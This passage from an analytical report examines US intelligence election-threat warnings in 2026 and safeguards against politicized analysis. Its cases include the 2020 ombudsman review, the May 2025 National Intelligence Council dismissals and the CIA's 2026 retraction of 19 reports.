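Curlee wants Congress to require that every released intelligence document at least identify the office that produced it and the date. This would take little effort and would help readers judge a document's origin, but presidents could still release only the documents that helped their case. Publishing assessments on a fixed schedule, whatever their findings, would make such selection easier to notice.

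### Warning channels in 2026

Most of the offices behind the 2024 warnings have since shrunk or closed. In 2025 the administration shut related units at the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and the Justice Department, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a program that tracks foreign interference. That summer ODNI began moving many of the Foreign Malign Influence Center's duties to the National Intelligence Council and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center.

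ODNI argued in a fact sheet that those two bodies already did the same work, and that the previous administration had used the center and its predecessors to justify suppressing free speech. The concern about speech is serious because a platform may take a warning from an intelligence agency as an order to delete a post. But one of ODNI's examples is contact with Twitter in October 2020, during Trump's first term and two years before the center existed. If the contacts with platforms were improper, ODNI could have restricted them and kept the public notices.

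The post of election threats executive still exists, and its duties include declassifying warnings for the public where appropriate, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. Nextgov's *ODNI assigns two officials to lead intelligence coordination on election threats* (2026) reported in May that ODNI had given the job to two officials jointly, after months in which it was unclear whether anyone held it for the 2026 midterms. ODNI said that it was providing briefings comparable to those in earlier election years. But the IC's annual public assessment of worldwide threats left out foreign threats to US elections for the first time in nearly a decade.

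CISA lost about a third of its staff in a year, but it can still issue warnings. In October it joined the FBI in warning the public about AI-powered cyberattacks on election officials and voters, according to EconoTimes' *FBI, CISA Warn of AI Cyber Threats Ahead of US Midterms* (2026). An opinion article in the Miami Herald says that the Election Security Group, which in election years normally turns intelligence on foreign threats into warnings and countermeasures, was absent in 2026.

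The IC was still producing assessments. In October it sent Congress a classified one, and Warner and Representative Jim Himes then told reporters that Russia was trying to harm the Democratic Party (Matishak, 2026, *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms*). They also said that access to intelligence had improved under the new intelligence chief, Jay Clayton (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms*). But both men are Democrats, whereas career officials had delivered the comparable news in 2024. Voters who distrusted the two lawmakers could not read the assessment.

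The trend was worse for state election offices and companies. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that federal cooperation with both was weakening. Two days before the midterms, Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026) quoted a CNN report that the channels for telling election officials about foreign threats were at their weakest since 2016. CNN had interviewed nearly a dozen election security experts, who said that intelligence officials were still tracking Russia, China and Iran but that cuts had made it much harder for them to pass the information on.

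Tearline appears to have escaped the cuts. In spring 2026, the University of Texas was recruiting students for the Intelligence Studies Project's *Tearline Research* team, at five to ten hours a week for the coming academic year. OpenAI and Meta have also reported on foreign influence operations that used their services, according to the Brennan Center, which urges companies to do this regularly and the government to tell platforms what it sees. But each company sees mainly what happens on its own services, so a campaign that writes its posts with one firm's chatbot and spreads them on another's network may look minor to both.

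## Protecting analysis from political pressure

The third need in the 2022 report is protection against politicization. Weinbaum and colleagues name no safeguard in their summary, but the intelligence community already had several when they wrote. Disputes before and since show how far those safeguards can withstand pressure from a president or agency head who wants a different answer.

### Where the distortion comes from

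Suppose the missile analyst concludes that a test is likely within the week, just as the president is about to open talks with the country. Her agency's director could put pressure on her from above by ordering her to write that a test is merely possible. She could also censor herself, softening the sentence without being ordered to because she remembers that the last analyst who spoiled a summit never briefed the White House again. Or her own bias may affect her analysis, if she thinks the talks are a mistake and reads the fuel trucks as proof of a test because she wants the talks to fail.

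A rule against improper orders does not prevent self-censorship, because analysts who censor themselves do so without being ordered to. The rule may also make an analyst's own bias harder to correct. A manager who suspects bias has good reason to edit the analyst's work, but the analyst may mistake the edits for political pressure.

Zulauf, the IC's ombudsman for analysis from 2018 to 2021, says leaders may edit a report to improve its evidence or reasoning, but not to fit a policy or a customer's preferences. He counts a change made to support a policy as politicization even if party politics has nothing to do with it.

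Outsiders will find that distinction hard to apply, because people rarely write down an improper reason. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a 2004 Senate report found no specific case of analysts being pressured to change their reporting on Iraq's weapons. People still argue about whether intelligence was politicized before that war, partly because they define politicization differently.

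### The rules and the ombudsman

In the intelligence reform law of 2004, Congress required the Director of National Intelligence to make someone responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence is objective and independent of political considerations. This requirement appears in the U.S. Code under *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*. The Director's office (ODNI) turned it into detailed standards in 2007 and approved revised versions in January 2015 and June 2023, according to its web page *IC Analytic Standards*.

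The 2015 version of Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards*, set the basic rules for analysis when the RAND report appeared. It requires analysis to be objective, politically independent, timely, based on all available sources, and consistent with nine tradecraft standards. Analysts must describe how good their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions, and consider other explanations.

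Some of these rules make quiet tampering harder. "Likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 percent, and "roughly even chance" means 45 to 55 percent, so an official who wants the softer phrase is asking for a different estimate. Analysts also have to explain how a major judgment differs from what they published before. They must keep likelihood and confidence in separate sentences, so the missile analyst would say in one sentence that a test is likely and in another that her confidence is moderate.

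But the directive sets no penalty for breaking these rules, and a later director can rewrite them. It also covers only analytic products, so a president can still say something different in a speech. That is reasonable, since an elected president may disagree with analysts. It becomes a problem when officials change the analysis to match the speech or present their own view as the IC's.

An analyst who sees this happen can go to the ombudsman, who may investigate, arbitrate and make recommendations in confidence. Analysts outside ODNI must normally try their own agency's procedures first. In 2022 the ombudsman also headed the ODNI group responsible for analytic standards. A memorandum that August, six months after the RAND report, made the post more independent. Under ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), as amended to put the memorandum into effect, the ombudsman holds no other ODNI position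 and reports to a deputy director.

The ombudsman still cannot order anyone to restore a deleted sentence or reinstate a dismissed analyst. The law protects the post better than a directive could, because only Congress can repeal a law. But the director chooses the ombudsman, so a determined director could choose someone unlikely to cause trouble.

### The dispute over the 2020 election

In 2020, analysts complained about how their leaders were handling intelligence on Russian and Chinese activity around the presidential election. Ombudsmen from three agencies brought the complaints to Zulauf, and in October the Senate Intelligence Committee asked him for a review. Almost all the analysts who spoke to him had asked their managers for help and told him they were not satisfied with the response.

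In the resulting report, ODNI (2021), Zulauf found "politicization from above and below". Richard Grenell, the acting Director of National Intelligence, delayed a National Intelligence Council memo for weeks that spring. The memo also went through what looked like politically motivated editing. His successor, John Ratcliffe, insisted on adding material about China to an August assessment although he knew that analysts disagreed. Ratcliffe told Zulauf that he was following the intelligence, and that a senior leader's questions about a report are not politicization.

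Lower-ranking analysts and managers had also behaved badly. Some China analysts appeared reluctant to send their work forward because they disagreed with the administration's policies and did not want to support them. When two of the council's officers wrote a dissenting memo on China, CIA managers pressed officers on loan from the agency, who would eventually have to return to it, to withdraw their support for the memo.

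The dispute arose partly from inconsistent definitions. Russia specialists had a formal document from 2017 defining "influence" and "interference", while China specialists had none, so analysts could describe similar activities in different terms. Policymakers noticed the inconsistency. Zulauf thought some of the leaders' changes were probably justified, but the leaders had not explained them to the people whose work they changed.

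ODNI's evaluators also graded the published election reports against Directive 203, as they usually do, and found no politicization. The evidence of politicization was in emails, earlier drafts and interviews. This weakens Zulauf's later assurance that surveys and evaluations show politicization is rare, because an evaluator who reads only the finished report would miss cases like this one.

Zulauf went to tell Ratcliffe that he believed Ratcliffe and other leaders had violated the law and IC directives. He had a signed resignation letter in his pocket in case Ratcliffe tried to fire him. Instead, Ratcliffe let the report go out unchanged and accepted its recommendations, which included more training and exchanges between the Russia and China teams.

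This was a success for the ombudsman, but it depended on Ratcliffe, who had two weeks left in office and a Senate committee waiting for the report. It also came two months after the election. Grenell had already left ODNI, so Zulauf did not interview him.

### RAND's 2024 study of trust

In a separate RAND study, *Has Trust in the U.S. Intelligence Community Eroded?*, Dictus, Shokh and colleagues (2024) looked at a longer period and asked whether policymakers' trust in intelligence had declined and why. Yuliya Shokh had also worked on the 2022 report. The Defense Department sponsored the study. The researchers reviewed the literature and interviewed about a dozen current and former officials, some of them anonymously.

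According to The Intercept (2024), researchers found that policymakers most often introduce bias to minimize the appearance of dissent, while the intelligence community does so mainly through self-censorship. Interviewees gave almost a dozen examples of the first Trump administration trying to influence intelligence, on subjects from Russian interference to mass shootings. One former official described a "culture of fear" and said people in the intelligence community grew tired of being bullied and withdrew. Another recalled that when analysts were going to report that Russia had done something, policymakers insisted on adding something about Iran.

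The study also found bias under Barack Obama. John Gentry, a former DIA analyst, said superiors told analysts to avoid terms that might prompt criticism of the administration's policy. He described "politicization by omission", in which analysts left subjects out of regular updates because the results might displease superiors. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, has written that the IC overlooked Russian information operations while Obama was trying to improve relations with Moscow. The 2022 report asks for earlier warning of interference. If Hayden is right, politicization was one reason the warning came late, and more open-source analysts would not have helped much.

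The report cites a 2015 survey at US Central Command, the military headquarters for the Middle East, in which over 65 percent of respondents believed that someone had suppressed or distorted their analysis in the face of the evidence. Respondents could have been describing editorial disagreement, politicization or a conflict with the command's existing judgments, so the survey cannot show how common political pressure was.

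Verdict's *Who Trusts the Intelligence Community* (2024), a column by a lawyer who has represented Guantánamo detainees, calls the study a perfectly adequate primer. The columnist counts eleven interviews and says they add nothing new. He also complains that the study describes how bias arises but doesn't answer the Pentagon's question of whether trust had changed over time.

Both criticisms are fair. About a dozen people can describe how pressure works, but they cannot show whether it was worse under Trump than under Obama, or whether trust fell. But the columnist's remedy, a large study of public attitudes, would measure something different, because the public can trust the IC while the president ignores it. In the University of Texas polls he cites, roughly six in ten Americans agreed each year that the IC plays a vital role, including in years when officials described a culture of fear.

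The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Intelligence Community's Politicization* describes the history more favorably, with the intelligence process insulated from policymakers' pressure since it began, apart from manageable exceptions. That may be true of direct orders, but it is harder to believe of self-censorship, which produces fewer complaints and leaves less evidence.

### The dismissals of May 2025

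In early 2025 the National Intelligence Council concluded that Venezuela's government was most likely not directing Tren de Aragua, a criminal gang. President Trump had claimed the opposite when he invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law, to deport alleged members of the gang.

Just Security reports that the chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, told the council's leaders to revise the assessment so that nobody could use it "against the DNI or POTUS". The council finished a new version in early April, with softer language but the same conclusion. The government released it in early May under the Freedom of Information Act.

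On May 13, 2025, Gabbard fired Mike Collins, the council's acting chair, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof, as Lillis reported for CNN in *Gabbard fires two senior intelligence officials focused on assessing threats to US*. Each had more than 25 years of intelligence experience. A spokesperson described the dismissals as part of an effort to end the "weaponization and politicization" of the IC, according to Defense One's *US spy chief fires intelligence leaders who disputed Trump’s Venezuela-gang claims* (2025).

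Gabbard's office told AP that the two had opposed Trump, but gave no examples. The Hill's *Gabbard fires top National Intelligence Council officials* cites a Fox News report that Collins was associated with Michael Morell, the former acting CIA director. Morell had signed a public letter suggesting that the Hunter Biden laptop story resembled a Russian operation. Even a close association would not show that Collins slanted an assessment of a Venezuelan gang.

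The critics have better evidence than Gabbard, because the chief of staff's stated reason for revising the assessment was political. By Zulauf's test, that reason is improper even if the revision improved some of the wording. Gabbard's reading is possible in principle. Zulauf had documented analysts who let their dislike of Trump's policies affect their work, and a director who found the same problem at the top of the council would have good reason to act. But Gabbard could have named the sentence that went beyond the evidence, or asked the ombudsman to investigate.

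The standards helped here, since the conclusion survived the revision and the public could read it, but they did not protect the two officials who had been in charge. Directive 203 does not limit whom a director may dismiss, and an ombudsman could at most have recommended that Gabbard reconsider. Other analysts could see that their bosses might lose their jobs even if a judgment survived.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the dismissals hurt morale. ODNI's staff fell from a little over 2,000 at the start of Trump's second term to 1,300 when Gabbard left in June 2026. But the administration was cutting many agencies, so the drop is weak evidence of how many people left because of political pressure.

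### The CIA's 19 reports

On February 20, 2026, Ratcliffe, now director of the CIA, ordered the agency to retract or substantially revise 19 of its reports. The CIA (2026) said they did not meet tradecraft standards or were not independent of political considerations. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had identified the reports, and an internal review led by the CIA's deputy director reached the same conclusion. Hoodline's *D.C. Spy Shake-Up as CIA Yanks 17 Biased Reports After Probe* (2026), citing the New York Times, says that the board had looked at about 300 reports and that the CIA withdrew 17 and revised two.

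The CIA published redacted versions of three of the retracted reports. They cover pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa (2015), contraceptive shortages during the pandemic (2020), and women's role in recruiting for white extremist groups (2021). Lyngaas (2026), in *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards*, notes that they date from the Obama, first Trump and Biden administrations respectively.

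Ratcliffe said there was "absolutely no room for bias" in the agency's work. The Federalist's *CIA Yanks 19 Docs Compromised by Leftist Activism* (2026), which supports him, says the 2015 report advocated new LGBT academic programs at universities in the region. If it did, Ratcliffe has a point, because Directive 203 forbids shaping analysis to advocate a policy. The report's claim that local governments were hindering US support for LGBT rights is easier to defend, because that support was US policy and the directive tells analysts to address what matters to their customers.

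In a 2026 statement from his office, *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products*, Sen. Mark Warner called the board's members political appointees and said that such decisions belong to intelligence professionals. The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem* reports that former intelligence officials also questioned the CIA's grounds for acting. It argues that the retractions risk teaching analysts which conclusions are acceptable. Curlee argues more broadly that firings and revoked security clearances teach people that only silence will protect their jobs.

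Directive 203 gave Ratcliffe a reason for the retractions and placed few limits on him. It requires each agency head to run a program for evaluating analysis, and it neither assigns the president's board a role nor forbids one. Ratcliffe was now enforcing a rule that Zulauf had accused him of breaking in 2021.

The retractions may have corrected real faults, but the CIA has not released enough to show that the review was fair. Outsiders cannot read the other 16 reports, and The Federalist itself says it is unclear how the 300 reports were chosen. If the board picked them at random, 19 failures would suggest that about one CIA report in 16 was biased. If it looked for reports on subjects the administration dislikes, readers can infer almost nothing about the agency's work from that number. The review would have been more convincing if the board had picked reports at random, named the standard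 each retracted report broke, and judged reports that helped the president's case by the same rules.

The critics' prediction is plausible, given what RAND's interviewees said about self-censorship, but it is hard to check because nobody can count the reports that analysts decide not to write. An annual, anonymous survey of analysts would give some evidence if it had separate questions about politics and ordinary editing, which the Central Command survey did not.
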